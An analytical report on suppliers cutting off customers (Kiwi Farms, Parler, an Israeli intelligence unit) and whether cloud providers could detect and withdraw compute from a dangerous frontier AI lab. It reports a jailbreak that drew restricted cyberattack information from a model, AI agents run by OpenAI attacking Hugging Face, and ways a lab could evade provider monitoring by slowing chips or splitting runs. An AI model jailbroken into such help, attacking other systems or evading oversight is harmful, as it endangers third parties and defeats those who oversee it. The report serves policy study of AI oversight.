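Kiwi Farms is the largest and longest-running online harassment forum, and some of its targets have killed themselves. *No Easy Way Out* (Vu, Hutchings and Anderson, 2023) uses the forum's whole public history up to the end of 2022, about 10.1 million posts by 59,200 active users. It also uses data from the forum's Telegram channels, posts from its main rival, Lolcow Farm, and estimates of traffic to the forum's six web addresses. Suppliers had dropped Kiwi Farms before without reducing its overall activity. Mastercard, Visa and PayPal did so in 2016, hundreds of small hosting companies did so between 2014 and 2019, and in 2021 its domain registrar gave it 14 days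 to find another.

In August 2022 a forum member sent police to the home of a Canadian trans activist with a false report of murders. On 22 August she started a Twitter campaign to make companies drop the forum. Her main target was Cloudflare, which protected the forum from floods of junk traffic that would otherwise have knocked it offline. Cloudflare at first refused, arguing that it should not police content without a court order. It dropped the forum on 3 September, citing an immediate threat to life.

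Cloudflare's withdrawal cut posting on the forum by only about 20%, because the forum stayed available at a Russian address protected by a Russian competitor, DDoS-Guard. When DDoS-Guard also left two days later, activity fell much further. Other firms followed, and by 18 September every address had failed, including the one on the dark web. The forum returned on 27 September. On 23 October Zayo, one of about 15 companies that run the internet's main long-distance networks, refused to carry its traffic, and posting stopped for another week. The forum came back on 30 October by sending its traffic through other networks, and it had only one more serious interruption that year, in December.

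The campaign therefore caused two outages of about a week each, after which posts, threads, active users and traffic all settled at roughly half their earlier level. About 87% of casual users left, but half of the core members stayed. Those core members, about 9% of users, had written around 80% of the posts. Some 1,500 newcomers arrived after the cut-offs, and for two weeks their posts scored 2 to 2.5 times higher for toxicity than before. Lolcow Farm gained no measurable activity. Activity on the Telegram channels rose when the forum was down and fell when it returned.

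On these figures, joint action did better than Cloudflare alone, but Amazon alone kept Parler offline for five weeks, more than twice as long as about ten suppliers kept Kiwi Farms offline. Parler had built its service on Amazon's machines, so Amazon could remove nearly everything at once. Each firm that dropped Kiwi Farms supplied only one part of its service, so the site's operator could replace the parts one at a time. He moved to another host, then to his own hosting company, 1776 Solutions, and wrote his own defence against junk traffic. How much a customer relies on a supplier may therefore matter more than how many suppliers act.

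The firms were also only loosely coordinated, acting one after another over two months as public pressure reached each of them, which gave the operator time to respond between cut-offs. Cloudflare had predicted that dropping the site would only slow it down. A simultaneous withdrawal by all of the firms might have done more, but nobody has tried it. Public pressure also faded. Tweets under the campaign's hashtag peaked at nearly 900 a day on 25 August and had almost stopped a few weeks after Cloudflare and DDoS-Guard acted, when the activist declared the forum dead.

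Vu and colleagues judged the campaign a failure if the aim was to close the forum, and possibly a success if the aim was only to damage it. Even the second conclusion calls for caution. They compared the forum with its own past, when it had been growing steadily, but they had no panels like Horta Ribeiro's to show where the casual users went, and no data on offline harassment. Losing half of the posts may have spared few victims if the most committed members did most of the harm.

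A supplier may be reluctant to cut off a customer that has few alternatives, because doing so causes more damage. In May 2023 Harica, a Greek organisation that issues security certificates for dark-web sites, announced that it would revoke those of the forum Kiwi Farms in three days. It postponed this the next day, after someone wrote to point out that only two organisations in the world issue such certificates. Harica decided to wait for the police because the forum had so little chance of replacing its certificates.

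### Unit 8200's recordings

Unit 8200 turned to Microsoft because it lacked the infrastructure to store a whole population's calls, according to Lawfare's account of the Guardian's investigation. By July 2025, Microsoft's Dutch data centres held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data. Intercepted calls made up as much as 8,000 terabytes of that, according to a Guardian passage quoted by IMI (2025), a German group that monitors militarisation.

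The unit moved the archive out of the Netherlands within days of the newspaper's August story, according to the newspaper's sources. Microsoft announced the cut-off about seven weeks after the story, which had given the unit ample warning. Copying 8,000 terabytes in a week takes a steady rate of just over 100 gigabits a second, which is heavy traffic but feasible for a large data centre.

The archive's destination is less clear. Intelligence sources told the Guardian that the unit planned to move it to Amazon's cloud, and neither Amazon nor the Israeli military answered the newspaper's questions. Ynet's *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says* reported only that the data "may now be shifting" there. IMI thought it likely that the move to Amazon had already succeeded, which the Guardian's sources had not claimed. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties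 alleged that the records went to Israel, in a complaint to the Irish data regulator described in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Data protection complaint filed against Microsoft in Ireland*. Both accounts could be right, since Amazon has data centres in Israel, but no one has publicly confirmed that Amazon took the calls.

Israeli media played down the effect. All Israel News cited a military radio journalist who said that the unit had prepared for the ban and was carrying on. Israel Hayom's *Microsoft cuts Unit 8200 off its cloud and AI services* (2025) expected analysis to be less efficient for a while, but not paralysed. These reports deserve some suspicion, because an army has good reason to claim that a cut-off did not hurt it. Israel Hayom also pointed out that Azure had given the military storage, fast processing and AI models for recognising patterns in what it collected.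 Files can move in days, but an organisation has to rebuild and test its tools on the new provider's systems.

A later criminal case in the United States suggests that the military's preparations had gaps. According to The Yeshiva World's *EVIDENCE AT RISK* (October 2026), prosecutors hold copies of six recorded phone calls by Mahmoud al-Muhtadi, whom they accuse of taking part in the attack of 7 October 2023. Israel's domestic security service, the Shin Bet, told the FBI that Israeli authorities had been unable to reach the original files since September 2025 because Microsoft had blocked the services that stored them. The defence had asked the court to halt authentication of the copies, and the court had not ruled. Nothing suggests that anyone deleted the originals. But the filing, for which The Yeshiva World is the only source, suggests that the cut-off blocked access to some data and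 affected an agency other than the one Microsoft was targeting.

Microsoft has since closed its review with the same findings as in September 2025, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* (2026). Because it never opened the military's files, Microsoft cannot say whether it ended the surveillance or only its own part in it. It promised stricter checks before signing deals with security agencies, regular reviews of its policies when political conditions change, and an anonymous channel for reporting concerns. These measures reduce the chance that Microsoft will host such a project again but don't affect projects that have already left.

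### Customers who prepared for a cut-off

Other customers acted before a supplier could drop them. An early example is Israel's Project Nimbus contract with Amazon and Google, which bars the companies from restricting service. Israeli officials wanted that clause because they feared that the companies might give in to employees or shareholders and worried about lawsuits abroad, according to the Guardian account reproduced in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google, Amazon agreed to stringent, unorthodox controls in Project Nimbus contract*.

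The International Criminal Court, which tries individuals for war crimes and other grave offences, chose to leave its supplier, Microsoft, after President Trump imposed sanctions on some of its officials. In October 2025 the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the court would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, and the court confirmed this, according to Digital Watch's *ICC to replace Microsoft Office with European open-source platform*. OpenDesk combines at least nine open-source programs, whose code anyone may use and change, as The Stack reported. The German state wholly owns ZenDiS, the company that maintains openDesk, and founded it in 2022 to make public bodies less dependent on foreign software, according to Brussels Signal's *International Criminal Court ditches Microsoft Office ‘to remain autonomous’* (2025).

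The International Criminal Court plans to replace Microsoft Office with OpenDesk, a European open-source suite. Microsoft has denied ever suspending service to the court, according to Particle.news' *International Criminal Court to Replace Microsoft Office With European Open-Source Suite OpenDesk*. The court's decision does not depend on whether it did. Its stated aim was to rely less on American technology providers, which have to obey American sanctions. The court wanted to remove the risk that a government order would force a supplier to cut it off, and no promise from Microsoft could rule that out. The court gave no date for the move, and office software is among the easier things to replace.

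Reactions of this kind weaken later cut-offs. When a supplier drops one customer, it warns all the others, and those most at risk of being cut off have the most reason to reduce their dependence while they still have service. Kiwi Farms went furthest, since its operator became his own supplier.

### What made replacement fast or slow

| | Parler | Kiwi Farms | Unit 8200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What had to move | A social network with about 2.3 million daily users | A forum with about 10 million posts | Up to 8,000 terabytes of recordings, and the tools to analyse them |
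| Scarce hardware | None | None | None for storage; AI services were harder to replace |
| Willing hosts | Few, but one small company was enough | Few, until the owner founded his own | Amazon, reportedly, which already served the Israeli government |
| Suppliers acting | Amazon, Apple and Google within about three days | About ten, one after another over two months | Microsoft alone |
| Time without service | Five weeks | Two outages of about a week | Probably little for the recordings, which moved before the cut-off |

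Customers with larger workloads did not always find it harder to move. Unit 8200 had far more data than the others but reportedly moved most of it before the cut-off, because it had money, advance warning and another large cloud company available. Parler was a modest business, but it had only a day and a half to leave, and its reputation deterred most hosts.

A frontier lab differs most from these customers in its need for hardware. Its models are easy to copy, since one with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, one four-thousandth of the archive that left the Netherlands within days. But the lab would also need tens of thousands of chips, and no counterpart to SkySilk has that many idle. A lab also could not become its own host within weeks, as the owner of Kiwi Farms did, because it would first have to buy the chips and find buildings and power for them.

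A lab would have an advantage over Parler and Kiwi Farms in finding a willing provider. Those sites brought a host bad publicity and little money, so mostly small companies with strong views on free speech would take them. Anthropic has committed more than $100 billion to a single supplier, and a cloud company that disliked its conduct would still have to weigh that sum. Parler stayed offline because hosts found it distasteful, whereas a lab would face a shortage of capacity and could try to outbid other customers for what was available.

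Suppliers might find it easier to coordinate against a lab, because fewer companies can supply it. The operator of Kiwi Farms could always find another network or host, while a lab that lost two or three of the largest cloud providers would have few alternatives. But a lab that buys from several of them, as Anthropic does, is in a better position than Parler was with Amazon, because it would still have the others if one cut it off.

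## Has a supplier ever withdrawn compute from a frontier AI lab?

In the closest cases, all from 2026, no supplier withdrew compute from a frontier lab because of the lab's conduct. SpaceX said it might reclaim the chips it was renting to Anthropic, then rented Anthropic many more. Amazon reported a safety problem with an Anthropic model to the US government but remained Anthropic's supplier. The big cloud companies kept their ties to Anthropic when the Pentagon announced that its contractors could no longer do business with the lab. OpenAI cut off a customer, the coding tool Cursor, but it withdrew access to its models, not computing power.

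Other, milder withdrawals may have gone unnoticed by outsiders, because a cloud company has little reason to explain publicly why it declined to renew a lease or sold a lab less capacity than the lab requested.

### Musk's claim to a right of reclaim

On 6 May 2026 Anthropic announced that it would rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, from SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. SpaceX had bought Musk's AI company xAI in February, so it also owned Grok, a rival to Claude. Anthropic needed more compute. It had planned for tenfold growth, but in early 2026 its revenue and usage were growing at a rate of eighty times a year, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic*, and it had begun to limit how much customers could use Claude. SpaceX had spare capacity because Grok had never attracted enough users to fill Colossus 1, and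 its training had moved to a newer site, Colossus 2.

Musk, who had called Anthropic evil three months earlier, wrote on X that he had spent time with its senior staff and was impressed. He added that SpaceX would rent compute to AI companies that took the right steps to make their AI good for humanity, but that it reserved the right "to reclaim the compute" if a customer's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". If SpaceX ever did this, it would be withdrawing compute from a frontier lab because of harm, without government involvement.

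Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, objected that Musk would presumably decide what counted as harming humanity, and called this a new kind of supply-chain risk for Anthropic. Amazon also judged Parler's conduct itself, but it did so under a written policy and after weeks of correspondence. Musk neither defined harm to humanity nor set a procedure for judging it, and he owned a competitor that would gain if Anthropic lost access to the chips.

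Musk had changed his mind about Anthropic in three months and could change it again. In *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago* (Roytburg, 2026), Gene Munster, a partner at the investment firm Deepwater Asset Management, gave the Anthropic deal an 80% chance of surviving for two years and attributed the other 20% to Musk's history of reversals.

It is unclear whether the contract gives SpaceX any such right. Roytburg noted that the companies did not mention it in their press release. SpaceX described the contract later that month in the prospectus for its share sale. The passage that Willison reproduced does not mention harm, but it is only a summary, so the full contract may contain more.

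A harm clause would add little to SpaceX's ordinary rights once the fixed part of the lease ends. Either side can then leave on 90 days' notice, and no account of the contract mentions a requirement that SpaceX give a reason, such as harm caused by Claude. The clause would help only if SpaceX wanted to act during the fixed period, or within days, as Amazon did with Parler. A supplier worried about a dangerous training run might well want to act that soon.

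If SpaceX withdrew compute for safety reasons but didn't say so, other suppliers would not learn that it thought Anthropic dangerous. They might assume that the companies had disagreed about price, or that SpaceX wanted the chips for Grok.

### How long SpaceX is committed

In May, Musk and SpaceX gave different accounts of the lease, which SpaceX and Anthropic have since enlarged. The first two values in the table are The Next Web's calculations, from *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*. The terms of the enlarged agreements come from Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026), which relied on Anthropic's prospectus.

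| Account | Term | How either side can leave | Greatest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX's prospectus, May 2026 | Until May 2029 | 90 days' notice | About $45 billion |
| Musk on X, late May 2026 | 180 days, possibly longer | 90 days' notice after that | $7.5 billion without an extension |
| Anthropic's prospectus, October and November 2026 | Until 2029, fixed until January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for another | 90 days' notice after those dates | $120.5 billion |

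In a post that The Standard quoted from a Reuters report, Musk wrote that SpaceX had asked for the six-month term because it might need the capacity back "if compute gets super tight". He promised Anthropic "a reasonable off-ramp". SpaceX's prospectus did not mention the six-month term. The gap between $7.5 billion and $45 billion mattered to investors because they were then deciding what SpaceX was worth.

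International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning* reconciles the two versions. It reports that the contract had an initial period of three months, after which either side could give 90 days' notice, so the lease would last at least about six months. That fits the prospectus and Musk's figure of 180 days, but not quite his wording, since he described a 180-day lease followed by the notice period, or about nine months in all. On either reading, the lease could run until May 2029 at the latest, but SpaceX was not obliged to supply chips until then.

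The same is true of the enlarged agreements, which the two companies signed and amended between May and October. Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which should happen in December 2026. Infobae roughly calculates that the agreements would end in late April and late June 2027 if SpaceX gave notice on the first day it could. SpaceX therefore has far more freedom to leave than Google, Amazon or Microsoft, whose contracts with Anthropic mostly cannot be cancelled unless one side commits a serious breach and fails to correct it.

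In July, after speculation that SpaceX might end the lease, Musk pledged never to cut Anthropic off "in a way that hurt them badly", according to Asianet Newsable's *SpaceX Chief Elon Musk Says Anthropic Is ‘Clear AI Leader’*. This is hard to reconcile with his statement in May. If Anthropic's AI were harming humanity, SpaceX could only help by taking away compute that Anthropic badly needed. Giving Anthropic time to find other chips would limit the damage to the company but do little to stop the harm.

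The possibility of SpaceX taking the capacity back came up again in November, for commercial reasons. On 11 November an account on X circulated a summary of a meeting between Anthropic and financial analysts, according to which the SpaceX agreements would end by the middle of 2027. Neither company confirmed it. Musk replied that SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back but expected the opposite to happen. A week later he told a New York Times conference that Anthropic would very probably keep renting and wanted much more, perhaps another 10 gigawatts, according to International Business Times UK's *'Can't Beat Them, Rent to Them'*. He did not announce a signed contract, and he had an interest in the deal continuing because SpaceX earns a large income from it. Infobae had seen no report of either side giving notice.

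Musk did not mention harm in any of these later remarks. His stated reason for wanting the chips back was that SpaceX might need them. If SpaceX took them back for that reason, the result would be displacement, because Grok or another customer would use them instead.

### Amazon took its concern to Washington

Amazon's dispute with Anthropic began with a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's restrictions. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public version of a more powerful model called Mythos 5, with restrictions meant to stop it from helping with cyberattacks. Researchers at Amazon found a series of prompts that led Fable 5 to give out some of the restricted information.

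On Thursday 11 June, Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, raised the matter with senior officials. He telephoned the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (Wheatley, 2026). By Friday evening the Commerce Department had used export controls to bar Anthropic from providing Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to foreign nationals, including some of Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. This was the first time the US government had used export controls to stop access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use, according to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026).

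Amazon may not have acted purely on its own initiative. Its spokesperson said that governments often ask it for advice on security risks, and an unnamed source told Politico that officials had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Nolan could not establish whether Amazon ran the tests at the White House's request.

Anthropic and the government also disagreed about how serious the problem was. Anthropic said the order resulted from a "misunderstanding" and that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak that did not defeat the model's safeguards in general. A person familiar with the company said Anthropic had 90 minutes to withdraw the model and had received no earlier warning of a threat to national security. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw Fable 5.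 According to Sacks, Amodei refused, and the government issued the order reluctantly.

Some outside evidence counts against Anthropic's description of the flaw as narrow. On 9 June Xander Davies of Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, wrote that his team had found a jailbreak within a few hours and was making "substantial progress" towards a universal one. After two more days, the team could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of a malicious task. But Amazon's jailbreak may have been different from the one Davies described, and it is unclear whether his team's work influenced the order.

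Amazon took its concern to a government and did not withdraw anything. Neither Nolan nor Wheatley reports that Amazon reduced the compute it supplied, and in October Anthropic still listed Amazon among its largest suppliers. The Commerce Department's order to Anthropic controlled who could use two models. Anthropic kept all its chips and could use them to run its other models or train new ones.

In some ways, escalating the problem did more than Amazon could have done by withdrawing its compute. If Amazon had stopped running Fable 5, Anthropic could have served the model from another company's cloud, but the government's order applied wherever the model ran. The order also singled out two models. Heim and colleagues thought a cloud company could not target specific models without seeing its customer's code or data. Amazon could identify the problem because it had access to the model and could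 test it like any other user.

Escalating also left the decision to government officials. It isn't known what Jassy asked them to do, if anything, but they cut off every user of both models within about a day. The administration was already in a legal dispute with Anthropic, and some critics suspected that this influenced the order. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked for the administration, wrote that he could not tell whether the order was aimed at Anthropic in particular or came from extreme caution about national security. Sacks denied any connection with the earlier dispute.

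Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a policy research group, warned that the order could make labs less open with the government about their models. Labs may become warier of their suppliers for the same reason. Amazon sells Claude to its customers, so it has good reason to test the model, but a lab that expects its cloud company to report what it finds may give that company less access.

### The Pentagon's ban on doing business with Anthropic

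The dispute that Sacks wanted to keep separate had started in February. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic would not permit its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government had previously used only for foreign adversaries. Hegseth also wrote on X that no company doing business with the US military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic", CBS News reported.

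Read literally, Hegseth's statement would have forced cloud companies with military contracts to choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic, because renting out servers is a commercial activity. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) warned that the consequences for Anthropic could be disastrous, because Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia had invested billions in it and also supplied the military. Anthropic's suppliers would all have had to leave at the same time, unlike the companies that left Kiwi Farms.

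The formal notice Anthropic received a few days later was much narrower. Amodei said it covered only the use of Claude as a "direct part of" military contracts, according to Fortune (2026). The cloud companies read it the same way. In a statement to CNN carried by KQ2, Microsoft said its lawyers had studied the designation and concluded that it could keep offering Claude to everyone except the Pentagon and keep working with Anthropic outside defence. *Tech giants say Anthropic tools will remain available for nondefense work* (2026) reported that Google and Amazon had said much the same by 6 March.

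Their public statements were mostly about selling Claude to their own customers, and only Microsoft and Google mentioned working with Anthropic more generally. Still, any company that wanted to drop Anthropic had an excellent excuse that week, and all three chose the interpretation that let them keep working with it. All three also had large sums at stake in Anthropic, so their choice shows little about how they would treat a customer they thought dangerous.

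Anthropic challenged the government in two courts. At a hearing in California, government lawyer Eric Hamilton conceded that Hegseth's post had no legal effect, according to S&P Global. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin granted a preliminary injunction. The injunction, which the U.S. Department of Energy published, forbids the Pentagon to enforce the ban on commercial activity "in any manner". On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on four of its five claims and found that the government had punished the company for publicly criticising it, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*.

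The Pentagon had also designated Anthropic under a second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, rejected Anthropic's challenge to that designation by two votes to one. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority held that the law requires no bad motive and depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors using it for defence work, but it does not stop anyone from selling compute to Anthropic.

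On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), thought the court would probably agree to a rehearing because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), considered such requests generally unlikely to succeed but this one more promising, given the dissent and the conflict with the California judgment. No ruling had been reported by early December.

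The designations that took legal effect therefore never required a cloud company to drop Anthropic. They restricted Anthropic's sales of AI to the military, whereas withdrawing compute would restrict its purchases of computing power. Only Hegseth's post covered both, and the government abandoned the broadest reading of that post in court.

The D.C. Circuit's reasoning could discourage a cloud company from withdrawing compute. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* interprets the ruling as depending on whether a supplier could deny, disrupt or limit something the government considers necessary. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asked whether a cloud company that threatened to shut off service over unpaid government bills might now count as a supply-chain risk. A company that cut off a lab whose model the military relied on might face the same accusation.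 That accusation would have been plausible in February, when Claude was built into the Maven Smart System, a military intelligence tool that ran on Amazon's cloud. No court has considered such a case, and the risk would shrink if the full D.C. Circuit reversed the ruling.

### OpenAI as a supplier and as a customer

Labs have been quicker to cut off their own customers. On 28 August 2026 OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to stop supplying its models to Cursor, a widely used programming tool. SpaceX had completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor's parent company, Anysphere, two weeks earlier. State of AI's *OpenAI Cut Cursor Off Over Musk* (2026) reports that OpenAI proposed to end service on 12 November, giving Cursor 76 days' notice, which OpenAI said was the longest the contract allowed.

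This looks like a cut-off between competitors, since SpaceX sells Grok and Musk was suing OpenAI's leaders. OpenAI instead said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service, and cited Musk's sworn admission that xAI had distilled OpenAI's data, meaning it had trained its own models on the output of OpenAI's. An outsider cannot easily separate the two motives, because OpenAI would have wanted to keep its models from a rival that copied them whether or not it also feared misuse.

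A change-of-control clause in the contract allowed OpenAI to leave if someone else bought Cursor's parent, though OpenAI said it had only a narrow window to do so. OpenAI's concern was about trust, but it did not have to prove that SpaceX had done anything wrong. A cloud company could ask for a similar clause tied to events that are easy to verify, such as a lab abandoning its published safety policy. It could then leave without showing that the lab was dangerous.

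OpenAI also acted in two steps, immediately refusing to supply Cursor with future models but keeping the existing ones running until the notice period ended. A compute supplier could likewise refuse a lab new capacity immediately and keep providing existing capacity until its notice period ended.

Cursor did not depend on OpenAI enough for the loss to be serious. Its chief executive, Michael Truell, said OpenAI's models handled about 5% of its traffic, and developers could still use their own OpenAI accounts within Cursor. Every one of Anthropic's compute suppliers would be harder to do without, so Cursor's calm response is weak evidence of how a lab would cope.

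Anthropic had cut off rivals before, and more abruptly. In June 2025, while OpenAI was trying to buy Windsurf, another coding tool, Anthropic ended most of Windsurf's access to Claude with less than five days' notice. It withdrew OpenAI's access that summer, and in January 2026 it cut off xAI's engineers, who had been using Claude through Cursor. But a few hours after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown said the company would increase the compute supporting Claude inside Cursor.

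Anthropic has not explained the difference. State of AI suggests that Anthropic wanted to keep the revenue and did not want to enforce its terms against SpaceX, which rents it Colossus. The revenue may be enough of an explanation, since Claude was the most heavily used family of models in Cursor. If the rental also played a part, SpaceX had already influenced Anthropic's conduct without threatening to take back the chips. That influence would have helped SpaceX's business, so a supplier's leverage over a lab need not serve safety.

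OpenAI is also a large customer for compute, and it gave its suppliers an occasion to withdraw it. In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. A supplier could have pointed to actual harm to another company instead of hypothetical risks. OpenAI's own systems did the damage, whereas Amazon dropped Parler over posts written by its users.

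Neither OpenAI's behavior after the attack nor the accounts of its disputes with Cursor and Anthropic show how its compute suppliers responded. A supplier could have suspended part of OpenAI's service, refused it new capacity, or made further supply conditional on better safeguards, but outsiders would probably notice only a suspension. Until more is known about what the suppliers did, the attack is not evidence that they acted or that they did nothing.

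## Could a cloud provider detect a dangerous lab, and would it be free and willing to act?

A cloud provider can usually tell that a customer is training a very large model. It can't tell whether the model is dangerous, or whether the lab is taking proper care, unless it reads the lab's code and data or the lab lets it test the model. Even if the provider found out, its contract would give it few ways to drop the lab, and it would lose a customer that pays it in several ways.

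### What a provider can see

Cloud providers meter their machines to bill customers and keep the machines running. Heim and colleagues worked out what a provider could learn about AI work from the usage records, partly by interviewing six commercial providers.

| Information | Examples | Does the provider have it? | Could a lab disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Name, billing address, internet addresses | Yes | Much of it |
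| Billing records | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Cluster measurements | Power use, traffic between machines | Yes | Partly, probably by running more slowly |
| Chip measurements | How busy the processors and their memory are | Some providers do | Partly, probably by running more slowly |
| The work itself | Code, data, training settings | No | It is already hidden |

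The billing records are enough to estimate how much computing a customer could have done:

*C = N × s × u × t*

The number of operations in a training run is the number of chips multiplied by each chip's peak speed in operations per second, the share of that speed reached in practice, and the time in seconds. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Heim and colleagues estimated that a customer would need around 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days to reach that threshold, with the chips running at 34% of peak speed. Very few customers rent that much, so a provider could limit close checks to them.

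The estimate covers everything the customer did on those chips. A lab with 60,000 of them might be training one huge model, training several smaller ones or answering users' requests. To tell these apart, a provider can look at patterns in chip activity and network traffic. A frontier training run in 2024 kept tens of thousands of chips steadily busy, with regular exchanges of data between machines and little traffic to the outside internet. In one study, software trained on records of more than 3,000 jobs sorted them among ten types of AI model with 95% accuracy.

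Heim and colleagues doubted that this result would carry over to a commercial cloud. The researchers in such studies had mostly run the jobs themselves, on a few kinds of hardware, and real customers' jobs and hardware vary far more. Even a 5% error rate might be too high for a provider that has to report its suspicions. Suppose a provider checks 1,000 large jobs, ten of which are undeclared training runs, and its software misclassifies 5% of each group. It will flag nine or ten of the training runs and about 50 other jobs, so roughly five out of six alarms will be false.

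Heim and colleagues expected the methods to work for inference and for a model's initial training on a very large body of data. They were less sure about the later stage, when a lab refines the model on smaller data sets, sometimes by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. A provider that monitors only the size of training runs could miss a dangerous ability that appears at this stage. A lab could also split a run among several providers to stay below a reporting threshold. Anthropic already divides its work among several providers for business reasons, so none of them sees all of it.

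Better measurement would still not reveal recklessness, because a careful lab and a careless one can train models of the same size on the same chips and leave similar usage records. Confirming that a lab ran a particular safety test requires access to its code or data, which providers promise not to inspect without permission unless the law compels them or they need to keep their machines working. Some newer chips contain a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, that can certify which program ran there. A lab could use it to prove that it ran an agreed test and got a certain result, without revealing the model. In 2024 nobody had fully proved the technique in commercial use, and it would work only if the lab agreed to it.

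Suppliers have mostly learned of problems by other means. Microsoft learned about Unit 8200's recordings from journalists, and Amazon found the flaw in Claude Fable 5 by testing the model after it went on sale. Neither route helps much with a model still in training, which outsiders can't test and few employees may know about. Providers therefore know least about a model during training, when withdrawing compute could do the most good.

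### The proposed role between labs and regulators

Heim and colleagues wanted providers to do four jobs in support of regulators: protect labs' models from theft, keep records of who uses how much compute, verify what customers tell them, and enforce the rules by restricting access. They did not expect providers to judge danger on their own. If the law required a lab to notify the government before a large training run, the provider would ask for proof of notification before releasing the chips. It would then compare the lab's stated plans with its own measurements and report any mismatch. The provider would only have to check whether the lab had met a condition set by someone else, whereas a provider that withdraws compute on its own initiative must also decide what the condition is.

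Egan and Heim worked out the record-keeping part in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. They borrowed the idea from banks, which must identify their customers and report suspicious activity. Checks would begin at about the amount of compute used to train GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, at an estimated cost of $50 million. Above that level, the provider would record the customer's directors and "beneficial owners", the people who ultimately own or control it, and ask what the compute was for. It would watch for use that did not match the stated purpose, report high-risk customers to the government and deny access where the rules required it.

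The suggested signs of high risk include a place on a sanctions list, close ties to a country of concern, unexplained funding, and a request for far more compute than the best existing models needed. A well-known American lab would normally trigger only the last. Anthropic's leadership and its use of chips, for example, are well known. The scheme is therefore much better at finding an unknown developer than at dealing with a known one that has become careless. Egan and Heim partly allowed for this by suggesting that providers could also check a lab's safety practices if the government made those practices compulsory.

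The banks' history is a reason not to rely on goodwill for such checks. American regulators did not enforce the reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. In 1985 a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports. Customers responded by splitting up their transactions to stay under the $10,000 reporting limit. A lab could avoid checks in a similar way by dividing a training run among providers.

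### What governments have adopted

In January 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers and report large AI training done on their services, according to Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024). Crowell & Moring (2024) traced the proposal to two executive orders, one from January 2021 on cyberattacks and one from October 2023 on AI. President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, which removed part of the proposal's basis.

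Since then, export controls have done the most to put customer checks into practice. In May 2025 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era worldwide licensing system for advanced chips that companies would have had to follow from that month. But it also warned that supplying cloud companies that train AI models for Chinese firms would raise a "red flag" about military use, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the bureau began in January 2026 to consider some chip exports to China case by case. One condition, printed in the Federal Register, was that the buyer use "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures" to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.

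Chinese companies could not buy the most advanced chips but were apparently still free to rent them in Southeast Asia, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closed much of this gap. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre that will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies that are based, or have a parent, in China, Macau or certain other countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reported an estimate that the limit equals about 750 H100s. That is about an eightieth of the 60,000 in Heim and colleagues' example, so the rule covers customers far smaller than a frontier lab.

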